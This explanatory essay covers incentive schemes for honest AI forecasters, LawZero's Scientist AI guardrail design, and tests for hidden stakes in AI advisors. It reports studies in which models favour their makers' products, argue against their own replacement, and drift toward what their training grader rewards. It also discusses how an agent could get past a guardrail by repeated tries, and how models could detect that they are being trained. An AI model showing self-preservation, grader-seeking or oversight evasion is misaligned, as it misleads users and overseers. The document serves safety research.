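Hudson's solution lets the founder always choose her favourite option without giving anyone a share of the profits. She asks two experts to forecast every option and believes the more favourable forecast for each option. She then takes the best option and pays each expert their own score minus the other's, so the two payments always sum to zero.

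An expert now gains nothing by steering her towards a predictable launch, because that raises both experts' scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. If one expert lies and says 20% for the home launch while the other honestly says 50%, she still launches at home, and the liar loses 0.18 to the other under the quadratic score. If one expert instead claims 60% for the foreign launch while the other honestly says 25%, she launches abroad, and the honest expert gains 0.245.

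The proof follows the same reasoning. Either expert can guarantee a score of zero by copying the other, so both must expect zero in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing their report. But if they had overstated a bad option enough for her to choose it, or understated the best one, at least one of them could earn more than zero by telling the truth, so neither kind of lie can occur in equilibrium. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring has this effect among rules that treat all experts, options and outcomes alike, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

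It is important to pay the difference rather than a prize for the winner. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, a 2023 study by Witkowski and others found that forecasters competing for a single prize have a reason to make their forecasts too extreme.

Experts paid this way have no reason to lie about the options the user rejects, but they also have little reason to assess them carefully. The user can correct this by sometimes choosing at random among the options she finds acceptable, so she never has to risk a disastrous one, as she would in the scheme of Chen and colleagues. She can narrow down a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to keep, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

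### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each action. A simulated user with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose an action that seemed good. Hudson designed the training to reward ordinary models for influencing that choice.

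The ordinary models became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they steered her towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose on both measures and the user continued to benefit.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Zero-sum training reduced the manipulation, and it worked best when the competitors were two slightly different versions of the same model, made by switching off random parts of the network. This setup reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for influence. Hudson suspects that the disagreements led the user to try a wider range of actions.

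The results held when Hudson changed the scoring formula, the way the user combined forecasts and the number of competitors. But a simulated user who picks from eight actions is very different from a founder, and the models could only output probabilities.

### Copies, strangers and what they know

The easiest competitor to find for an AI system is a copy of itself. Two copies always have a combined score of zero, so colluding can't raise or lower it. If the model had some other reason to prefer a foreign launch, both copies could claim 20% for the home launch and each would still score zero, as they would if both were honest. An expert who cared only about the score would abandon the shared lie to gain 0.18. Copies that shared a preference might not, and they could tell the same lie without communicating.

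Copies are also likely to make the same honest mistakes. If both overestimate the foreign launch's chance of success, the founder will try it and the results will correct the error. But if both wrongly put the home launch's chance at 20%, she will go abroad every time, and there will never be any home results to correct the estimate.

Using models from different developers would make shared mistakes and preferences less likely, but the two models would then have different information. Hudson's proof assumes that both experts know the true probabilities, and handling unequal knowledge is still an open problem.

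An invented case shows how it could cause trouble. Suppose the chance of success is 65% at home and 25% abroad. One expert knows this, while the other believes the chances are 55% and 60%. If the informed expert is honest, the founder launches at home and the expert earns 0.02 for the slightly better forecast. If the informed expert instead says 50% for the home launch, the founder believes the rival's 60% and goes abroad. The informed expert, who honestly said 25% for that launch, now earns 0.245. The expert profits by hiding good news about the home launch, so that the founder acts on the rival's mistake and chooses a launch that will probably fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer's restriction is meant to prevent this.

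The informed expert does have to guess what the rival will say. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, experts who report without seeing one another's reports can have a strict incentive to be honest, even if the user never randomises. Each expert still sees some chance that the user will choose any given option, because the other experts might say anything. This incentive would be weak between AI systems trained on much the same text, since each could probably predict the other well.

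Random choice would deal with both problems. If the founder randomly took the less promising option one time in 20, and divided each score by the probability of choosing the option it was for, she would eventually discover that the copies were wrong about the home launch. The informed expert in the other example would score 0.265 by being honest and 0.22 by hiding the good news. A user who makes many small decisions, such as a shopkeeper testing window displays, should probably randomise. Competition is more useful for a decision too serious to leave to chance, provided the user has some reason to think the two experts know roughly the same things.

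## Training a predictor without feedback from its answers' consequences

Random choice and competition both reward the expert according to what happens after the user acts, and then try to offset the stake this creates. Bengio and colleagues propose removing that reward, so that an answer's consequences cannot affect the training of the system that gave it. Their design develops the earlier proposal for a Scientist AI, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it. The design centres on a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

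### One claim, from the newspaper to the answer

Suppose the head of a bank tells a newspaper that the bank has enough cash to pay its depositors. An ordinary language model would learn from the article how people talk about banks. Scientist AI would first rewrite the sentence as a record that the head of the bank said this to that newspaper on that day, and the record would be true even if the bank were nearly out of cash.

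Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting *contextualization*. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record of who said what, where and when.

The predictor then has to explain why the head of the bank made this claim. Another component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might help, and it must always include the claim itself, "the bank has enough cash". The predictor assigns that statement a probability. Its target is the *posterior*, the probability that follows from its starting assumptions (the *prior*) and all the records.

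As an invented example, suppose 80% of such banks have enough cash, and the heads of 95% of the sound banks and 90% of the unsound ones publicly say that their bank does. The statement then raises the probability that a bank has enough cash only from 80% to about 81%, because almost every bank's head would have made it. A measured cash balance could change that probability far more.

Repeating a claim has little effect for the same reason. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would tend to repeat the claim, but a predictor trained on contextualized records would mainly learn about the people who make it. The designers hope the predictor will likewise treat text written to flatter, threaten or plead as evidence about its writers instead of imitating it.

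Now a reader asks how likely a run on the bank is. The predictor's probability goes to the *scaffold*, the separate program that chooses among self-consistent forecasts. Before releasing the forecast, the scaffold also uses the predictor as a *guardrail*, a check that withholds an answer predicted to cause harm. For this check, the predictor estimates how likely a harm named by the designers would be if the newspaper released the forecast and if it released nothing.

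The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ *α*

Suppose the named harm is a run, with a probability of 75% if the newspaper publishes nothing and 90% if it publishes a forecast of 90%. Publishing raises the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. If *α* is 0.69, the guardrail blocks any answer that at least doubles the odds of harm, so the newspaper prints nothing. Using log-odds also makes the check sensitive to rare disasters. An increase in probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it multiplies the odds by about ten.

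LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

The guardrail gives the system as a whole a stake in the outcome. But that preference, like the criteria for choosing among forecasts, is in a rule that people can audit rather than in the predictor.

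### What training may not reward

A training process has *consequence invariance* if it never favours a predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecaster whom people listen to will always have some influence, so the designers remove the reward for using that influence.

Training a predictor without feedback from its answers' consequences rules out several common practices. Developers cannot reward the predictor for what happens after they release an answer, which excludes training on users' ratings and reinforcement learning on live questions. They also cannot release several saved versions of the predictor and keep the one whose forecasts turn out best, or add the effects of its answers to the data during the same training run. The rule covers predicted consequences as well as real ones, so developers cannot ask the predictor which version of itself would do the most good and then train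 towards that version.

Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences. For example, the scaffold may need an estimate of how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper published a forecast of 60%. The 60% here is an *intervention*, a value set from outside regardless of what the predictor would have said. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which a forecast changes the outcome and adding the results to the training data. Training then penalises the predictor for misjudging how depositors react, but never because a bank failed.

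Developers could train the predictor's beliefs about how the world works only on past records, then hold those beliefs fixed while training the forecasts that follow from them. This would prevent any forecast about the future from changing what the predictor concludes about the past.

Training a predictor this way slows its learning. A human forecaster improves by seeing how last week's forecasts turned out, but Scientist AI can learn from its released forecasts only when developers train a new version.

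### Swapping equally likely futures

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. If someone will toss a fair coin after training ends, a training process with no preference about the future should work in exactly the same way when heads and tails are swapped. A process that favoured a predictor for making heads more likely would favour a different one after the swap.

Let *σ* be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and exchanges only futures that are equally likely under the prior. Applying *σ* to a predictor *Q* gives a predictor *σQ* that answers the relabelled version of each question. The score used in training, *J*, is consequence-invariant if *J*(*σQ*) = *J*(*Q*) for every such *σ*. The training process *ν* is consequence-invariant if every step satisfies

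*ν*(*σQ*ₜ | *σQ*ₜ₋₁) = *ν*(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁)

Here *ν*(*Q*ₜ | *Q*ₜ₋₁) is the probability that one training step turns the predictor *Q*ₜ₋₁ into *Q*ₜ. If someone relabels the predictor before the step, the step must produce the relabelled *Q*ₜ with that same probability.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but the first one's answers lead to heads and the second one's lead to tails. If the first had a higher training score because of the heads, then swapping the labels should give it the lower score, since its answers would now lead to tails. But an invariant score doesn't change when the labels are swapped, so it can't favour a predictor for leading to heads.

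The strength of the definition depends on how many equally likely futures there are to swap. A bank's collapse and its survival are seldom equally likely, and they differ in too many other ways for a simple relabelling to swap them. The swaps that certainly exist involve pure chance, such as coins not yet tossed. The definition doesn't apply to anything the past already settles.

### Steering a marker along a line

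Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. Every forecast in that range is a fixed point, so requiring accuracy does not limit how the predictor uses its influence.

Suppose a predictor announces a 75% chance that the marker's next step will be to the right whenever the marker is left of +5, and a 25% chance whenever it is right of +5. The marker drifts to +5 and then spends about 78% of its time within one step of it. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the moves would find them perfectly accurate.

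Now exchange left and right. If all forecasts were equally likely under the prior, this mirror image of the world is as likely as the original. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step to the right from position *z* the same chance as a step to the left from −*z*:

*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

An invariant predictor has to announce 50% when the marker is at 0. It can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides of 0, because that would require it to announce 75% at both +3 and −3, and the equation requires 25% at −3 if it announces 75% at +3.

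The equation doesn't protect against a target that is symmetric about 0. A predictor that announces 75% to the left of 0 and 25% to the right satisfies the equation and holds the marker near 0 just as firmly. A predictor that drives the marker away from 0 in both directions also satisfies the equation, as does one that pulls the marker to whichever of +5 and −5 is closer. The symmetry only prevents the predictor from preferring one side to the other.

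The bank's forecaster had this kind of stake. It preferred forecasting 10% or 90% to forecasting 60%, but was indifferent between 10% and 90%, so swapping collapse and survival would not have exposed the preference. The plain rule about training removes it, because the predictor's forecast can never improve its score by changing the outcome.

More symmetry gives more protection. In another version, the positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the marker's starting point is set at random after the predictor is in use. All the positions are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. Few real questions have this much symmetry, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but don't analyse further.

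### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training that never rewards influence might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Since the guardrail relies on the same predictor, a dangerous one would have to repeatedly underestimate harm on the questions that matter.

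They group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at the start, when the network's internal numbers are random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The trained predictor must fall in some band. In each band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most *C* times the band's original share of dangerous predictors, and that share is at most *R*. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is at most *C* × *R*. If no band has more than two dangerous predictors in a million before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the chance is at most 1 in 5,000. If training could multiply it by 500,000, the bound would be 100%, which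 is useless.

The case for a small *R* applies to harms that require many mistakes in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies in total. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be 1 in 10^20,000, a figure they offer only to give a sense of scale.

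An appendix treats the errors as if they were spread evenly over all directions in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one for each question. If *m* of those dimensions matter for the harm, they receive a share *m*/*d* of the total squared error on average. The chance that they receive a larger share *v* is at most

exp[−(*d*/2) × (*v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*)))], where *b* = *m*/*d*

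If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, the average share is 1%, and the chance of a share of 2% or more is below 1 in 10^849.

But neural networks don't make errors this evenly. A predictor that had wrongly learned that it is harmless to agree with a distressed person could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one misconception. If one predictor in 1,000 had it, *R* would be at least 1 in 1,000 however many users there were. The appendix includes the caveat that harmful predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely with little effect on the loss. It seems plausible that a single mistaken generalisation could cause this.

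The argument that *C* is small depends on consequence invariance. Because the training signal does not push towards harm, training could find the dangerous predictors only by accident. This could happen if the dangerous predictors shared a feature that training responds to, such as an unusually steep loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether such features predict dangerous behaviour among predictors with similar losses.

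They acknowledge that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. *R* is especially hard to compute because it includes the share of dangerous predictors among random networks that happen to be as accurate as trained ones, and a developer could generate random networks for a lifetime without finding one that accurate.

### Where the proofs stop

The proof of the bound assumes that *C* is finite, and the bound is reassuring only if *C* × *R* is small. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior is consequence-invariant, and the formula for evenly spread errors has a proof too. They argue, but don't prove, that *R* and *C* are small for realistic harms and that a training score that rewards consequences violates the formal definition. They leave the exact relation between the definition and the practical rule for later work.

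The case for accuracy also assumes that the predictor will come to interpret "the bank has enough cash" as a reader would. It further assumes that, given enough data, explanations based on facts will outperform those based only on what people tend to say.

The theorem measures danger by the posterior's predictions, which may differ from what would really happen. If the records contain no sign that forecasts can start bank runs, even a perfect copy of the posterior would let the forecast through, and this would count as safe under the theorem.

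Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee that the posterior's approved answers together stay within the limit on harm, so this must also be assumed. A guardrail that blocks any doubling of the odds would let through an answer that raises them by 5%, but a hundred such answers could multiply the odds by about 130.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. This result does not involve *C* or *R*, but it does not establish how much computing power is enough or how the predictor might behave with less.

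### Could it acquire goals anyway?

A predictor might acquire goals that nobody rewarded. To forecast what a fraudster will do, it needs a good model of fraud. A network that has learned to plan in order to predict planners might also use that ability to choose its own answers.

Bengio and colleagues reply that modelling a fraudster is different from being one, and that training doesn't reward the predictor for becoming one. A hidden goal could do serious harm only through a long series of false reassurances to the guardrail, each of which would move the predictor away from the posterior and so tend to increase its loss. The Explainer is meant to make this even harder, because it must state its reasons in words and the predictor must assign those reasons consistent probabilities. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which should hinder long plans, though the scaffold can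 restore some memory by including earlier questions in its queries.

They admit that the network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, and this design solves only part of it.

The reply works best against the reward-seeking that reinforcement learning may encourage. The full design uses no reinforcement learning on the results of answers, and it doesn't start from an existing language model, which might already seek reward. Against a goal that arises by chance, the reply amounts to the claim that *C* and *R* are small.

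### Feedback through the next version

Developers will eventually want to train a new version of the predictor on newer records, and by then its forecasts will have affected the events in those records. If a published forecast of 90% started a bank run, the new version will learn from records that include that run.

Bengio and colleagues allow this if the run enters the new data as an ordinary event. The new version is then scored on how well it explains the run, and the old version, whose training is over, gains nothing from having caused it. This answers the worry about reward, but the predictor will still shape its own evidence, as the bank's forecaster did when repeated retraining confirmed a forecast of either 10% or 90%. If the records also show which forecast the newspaper published, the new version can at least learn that the forecast contributed to the run.

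Customers could also restore the feedback, much as readers' clicks did when a company kept its best-performing recommender. Bengio and colleagues rule out using the results of deployment to select future predictors, but a company does this when it drops whichever version its customers complain about, even if the training code stays the same. A business that depends on its customers would find this very hard to avoid.

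### Checking the training instead of the answers

An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell whether the developers followed the rule. The predictor that steered the marker to +5 never made an inaccurate forecast, and someone could have caught it only by thinking of the mirror image and comparing its answers on both sides. Bengio and colleagues agree that the property is hard to certify from behaviour. They would build it into the training score instead. An inspector could then look for it there and also check the rules for updating the network and choosing among saved versions.

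That is a reasonable answer for an auditor with full access to the developer's records, but it doesn't help a newspaper that buys a company's forecasts and sees nothing else. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that researchers could test the argument by searching for dangerous predictors among those whose loss falls within a narrow band. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though finding none would not confirm it.

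### An agent with goals around a predictor without them

A system that only estimates probabilities can't run an experiment or book a flight, so it might lose out to AI agents that can. Bengio and colleagues would put those abilities in the scaffold, whose goals people can read. The scaffold may let an untrusted AI agent propose actions, provided the guardrail checks each one. They don't claim to have shown that such a combination is safe, or that several of these predictors would be safe together.

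The argument has a gap when the predictor serves as a guardrail for an agent. The theorem covers predictors whose errors combine to produce a harm, but not isolated, accidental errors. An agent pursuing its own goal can find those errors by trying many plans, even if the predictor has no hidden goal. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, at random, and the agent tries 5,000 different harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99%.

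A more capable guardrail would make fewer mistakes for the agent to find. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the guardrail had to be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. Stopping an agent after a few rejected plans would also help, because the agent couldn't keep trying until one passed.

### Who chooses the data and the harm

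The predictor's builders choose its records and prior, and decide which records count as facts. A builder who owned shares in the bank could leave out reports of its losses. The training would still be consequence-invariant, and the predictor's honest forecast would be that a run was unlikely. The brokerage that kept whichever honest model suited it would have the same advantage.

Bengio and colleagues' argument requires a neutral prior and neutral data. They think it would be hard to choose data that steers the predictor towards a particular result, and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they don't analyse how to prevent such attacks. Omitting unfavourable reports about one bank seems much easier than the elaborate manipulation they have in mind.

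Someone also has to define harm, which was already a difficulty in choosing among the founder's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues observe that a definition that a powerful system couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their definition doesn't have to be that robust, because it determines what the guardrail blocks and the predictor never pursues it as a goal.

A poor definition of harm can still hurt people. If the newspaper defines harm as a run on the bank, the guardrail will suppress forecasts that would have let some readers save their money. The predictor can't determine which definition is right. In LawZero's words, the design produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but that doesn't make the predictor moral, since it can predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

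Even withholding an answer isn't always safe. If the newspaper publishes a forecast every Monday and then skips one, depositors may suspect that the missing forecast was bad. The guardrail treats silence as the cautious choice, but Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis.

### What LawZero has built

So far LawZero has published much more argument than measurement. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the safety argument, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says that experiments to test those assumptions are still to come. Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualization must achieve but provide no finished method for doing it. The scaffold depends on accurate answers about what would happen if the predictor announced a given number, and Fornasiere and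 colleagues say that getting such answers is still an open problem.

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured one experimental study, which tested existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while they processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained and behave differently afterwards. That would be a problem for many safety methods. The study doesn't show whether Scientist AI works.

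Bengio and colleagues propose some tests that researchers could run early. They could ask the predictor whether a claim is true and, separately, whether a given person would assert it, then check that the two answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate a question to see whether the probability stays the same. For comparison, they could retrain an existing language model on contextualized data.

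LawZero now has the means to try. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*) and had about 40 staff by July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). That month LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the core components at scale. By September it had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany (The Korea Times, 2026, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*).

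Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini. The predictor would then check agents that can try one plan after another, and the safety bound gives no guarantee for that use.

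## Testing an advisor for a hidden stake

A newspaper that buys forecasts from an AI developer usually can't see how the developer trained the model, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't rule out a stake. But the newspaper can ask the model the same question twice, changing only who gains from the answer. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the facts is influencing them.

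### Matched questions

The tester starts by listing who or what might gain from the advice. For a shopping assistant, the list would include the company that runs it, the sponsors and the developer of the underlying model. It should also include the model's training score, and the model itself if users might ask whether to replace it.

For each possible stake, the tester writes pairs of questions that differ only in who gains. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot which of two AI subscriptions to buy, and the chatbot's developer makes one of them. The tester describes both subscriptions and asks for a recommendation, then swaps the names without changing the prices or features and asks again. An advisor that relied on the descriptions would recommend the same features both times, whereas one that favoured its developer would recommend the developer's subscription both times.

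The order of the options matters too. Pinkowish, in *LLMs Play Favorites*, gave four models sales proposals from four AI companies, identical except for the names, and rotated their order over more than 5,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the company listed last in 37% of its runs, the one listed first in 33%, and each of the two in the middle in about 15%. If Anthropic had always come last, the model would have seemed to favour its maker.

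A forecaster's stake may have nothing to do with names. It may, for example, be a preference for predictable outcomes. To check for this, the tester can invent a bank and describe how its depositors react to forecasts, so that a forecast of either a 50% or a 90% chance of failure would be accurate. For a mirror-image bank, the two accurate forecasts would be 50% and 10%. A model that favours survival will answer 50% and then 10%, one that favours failure will answer 90% and then 50%, and one that favours predictability will answer 90% and then 10%. A model that just picks the lower number would also answer 50% and then 10%, but asking for the chance of survival instead would expose it.

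Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The tester should run the questions with and without this step, and should tell the model in some trials that people will read its reasoning and in others that nobody will. If a preference shrinks when the model is told that people will read its reasoning, the preference may be larger in ordinary use. Whoever scores the advice should see only what the customer would see.

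The tester also needs to test the version that customers use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search for *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). On average, the websites behind ChatGPT's answers overlapped by only 12% with those behind answers from OpenAI's programming interface for developers, and the figure for Gemini was about 15%. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so a single pair of answers provides almost no evidence.

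### How many trials it takes

Suppose the chatbot recommends its developer's subscription in 58% of 400 trials, and the same subscription under another company's name in 50% of another 400. The gap is 8 percentage points, but some of it may be luck. For two groups of *n* trials with rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% interval for the true gap is approximately

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

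The margin of error here is 6.9 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 15 points. The chatbot probably favours the name, but the test can't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

Clearing an advisor takes many more trials. No test can establish that a gap is exactly zero, so the tester has to decide how small a gap would be harmless. If that limit is 2 points and both rates are near 50%, the tester needs about 5,000 trials per group to shrink the margin of error to 2 points. The whole interval then falls below the limit only if the measured gap is zero or negative, which happens about half the time with an unbiased advisor. For an 80% chance of clearing an unbiased advisor, the tester needs about 9,800 trials per group.

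Using the same questions in both groups makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the tester puts 400 questions to the chatbot under both names, and its recommendation changes on 60 of them, 46 times in its developer's favour and 14 times against. The gap is again 8 points, but the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points because questions with consistent answers no longer add noise.

Repeating a few questions many times adds less information than the number of answers suggests. If the wording of a question accounts for a fifth of the variation in the answers, asking 20 questions 20 times each gives only about as much information as 83 independent trials. The tester also should not compare many pairs of companies and report the largest gap, because in 20 independent comparisons an unbiased advisor has about a 64% chance of showing at least one gap whose 95% interval excludes zero.

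### Recommending the maker's products

Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to recommend competing AI models for work such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models ranked their own companies' products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving the product up one place in every fifth answer. OpenAI's models showed the strongest tendency to do this.

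The gap is small, and a benchmark doesn't measure everything a customer cares about, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in quality. Pinkowish's identical proposals only partly avoid this problem. Two OpenAI models strongly favoured OpenAI's proposal even when the prompt didn't mention who had made the models. But a sensible advisor that sees a company's name might expect better service if it knows the company to be reliable.

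A tester can avoid this problem by changing the advisor's identity instead of the product's name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) discovered this method by accident in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o paired its own name with pleasant words and Gemini's with unpleasant ones about 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, it did so 53% of the time, close to chance, apparently because it often couldn't identify itself there.

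The researchers could therefore assign the model an identity. When they told GPT-4o it was ChatGPT, it gave a proposal for GPT-powered security software an average rating of 5.74 and the same proposal with Gemini 5.62. When they told it it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.60 and 5.88. The software's quality can't explain the reversal, because the software hadn't changed. Across tests involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

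Both of those models are now old, and the bias does not appear in every task. *The Quiet Bundling* tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 inside their makers' coding tools and found that neither reviewed its own company's code more favourably. A business using one of these agents to choose a supplier would still have to test that decision separately.

### Judging their own work

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes a model grades its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied the tendency of models to score their own text higher than other models' text when human readers considered the two equally good.

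Later work suggests that much of this apparent favouritism is ordinary confusion. A judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared a judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for other models' inferior answers to the same questions. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 35%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

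Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, then rated all the selections without knowing whose they were. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 4.88 out of 7 and the other models' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The models' overall preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put more than four-fifths of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

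The judges then rated selections with labels attached. On average, they gave a selection about 4.9 when the prompt called it "your own" and about 4.5 when the prompt attributed it to another language model. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "your own" label, and the real source made almost no difference. A tester who ran only the blind version would have missed this bias, although a developer could easily avoid it by leaving the labels out.

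Newer models may be less affected. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them more.

### Advising on their own replacement

A company might ask its AI system whether to replace it with a newer one. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 23 models 1,000 invented cases of this kind, in which the new system scored slightly better on average. Each model answered every case twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one but installing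 the new system when it played the new one.

Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rate was 78% for Grok 4 Fast, 61% for GPT-5.2, 20% for GPT-5.1 and under 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that answered at random would do this 25% of the time and would argue against itself in both roles equally often. Grok 4 Fast never argued against itself in both roles, so random answers can't account for its result.

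Reluctance to replace a working system can be reasonable, since changing systems costs money. To check whether this explained the models' answers, the researchers also asked each model to consider the two systems as an outsider. One version of Qwen3-30B agreed with its outsider opinion about 87% of the time when it played the replacement, but only 32% of the time when it played the system in use. Models playing the system in use often invented switching costs that the prompt had not mentioned, and they dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

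The models may have been only playing the part the prompt gave them, as a lawyer argues for a client. Telling the same Qwen model to put the company's interests above its own lowered its rate from 77% to 48%, and telling it to accept replacement lowered the rate to 32%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a model has a lasting wish to survive. But the advice is equally bad for the company deciding whether to upgrade, whether or not the model has such a wish.

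An advisor with a low rate of self-preservation can still give bad advice. If it always recommended its rivals, it would pass a test for self-preservation and still cost its users money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against itself in both roles in about 24% of cases. In a separate test with real models and their published scores, it agreed to be replaced at least half the time for almost every challenger, including some with lower scores.

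More reasoning usually reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 70% with little reasoning to 38% with a lot. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose among options that included itself. The bias fell because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose the other options more evenly.

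Testers should count such refusals separately. Suppose a model picks itself in 60 of 100 trials and a rival in 40. With more reasoning, it picks itself in 30, picks the rival in 20, and declines to choose in 50. The model now picks itself half as often overall, but still does so in 60% of the trials where it makes a recommendation.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Swapping company names can't reveal whether a model has a stake in its training score. To test for that, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If each copy writes code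 in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

The researchers needed to teach the copies about both parties because, in early trials with documents about only one, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. A change in style therefore didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. The researchers taught these beliefs through training because a model might recognise a grader's preference stated in the prompt as a test.

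The researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively, then tested the method on them. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

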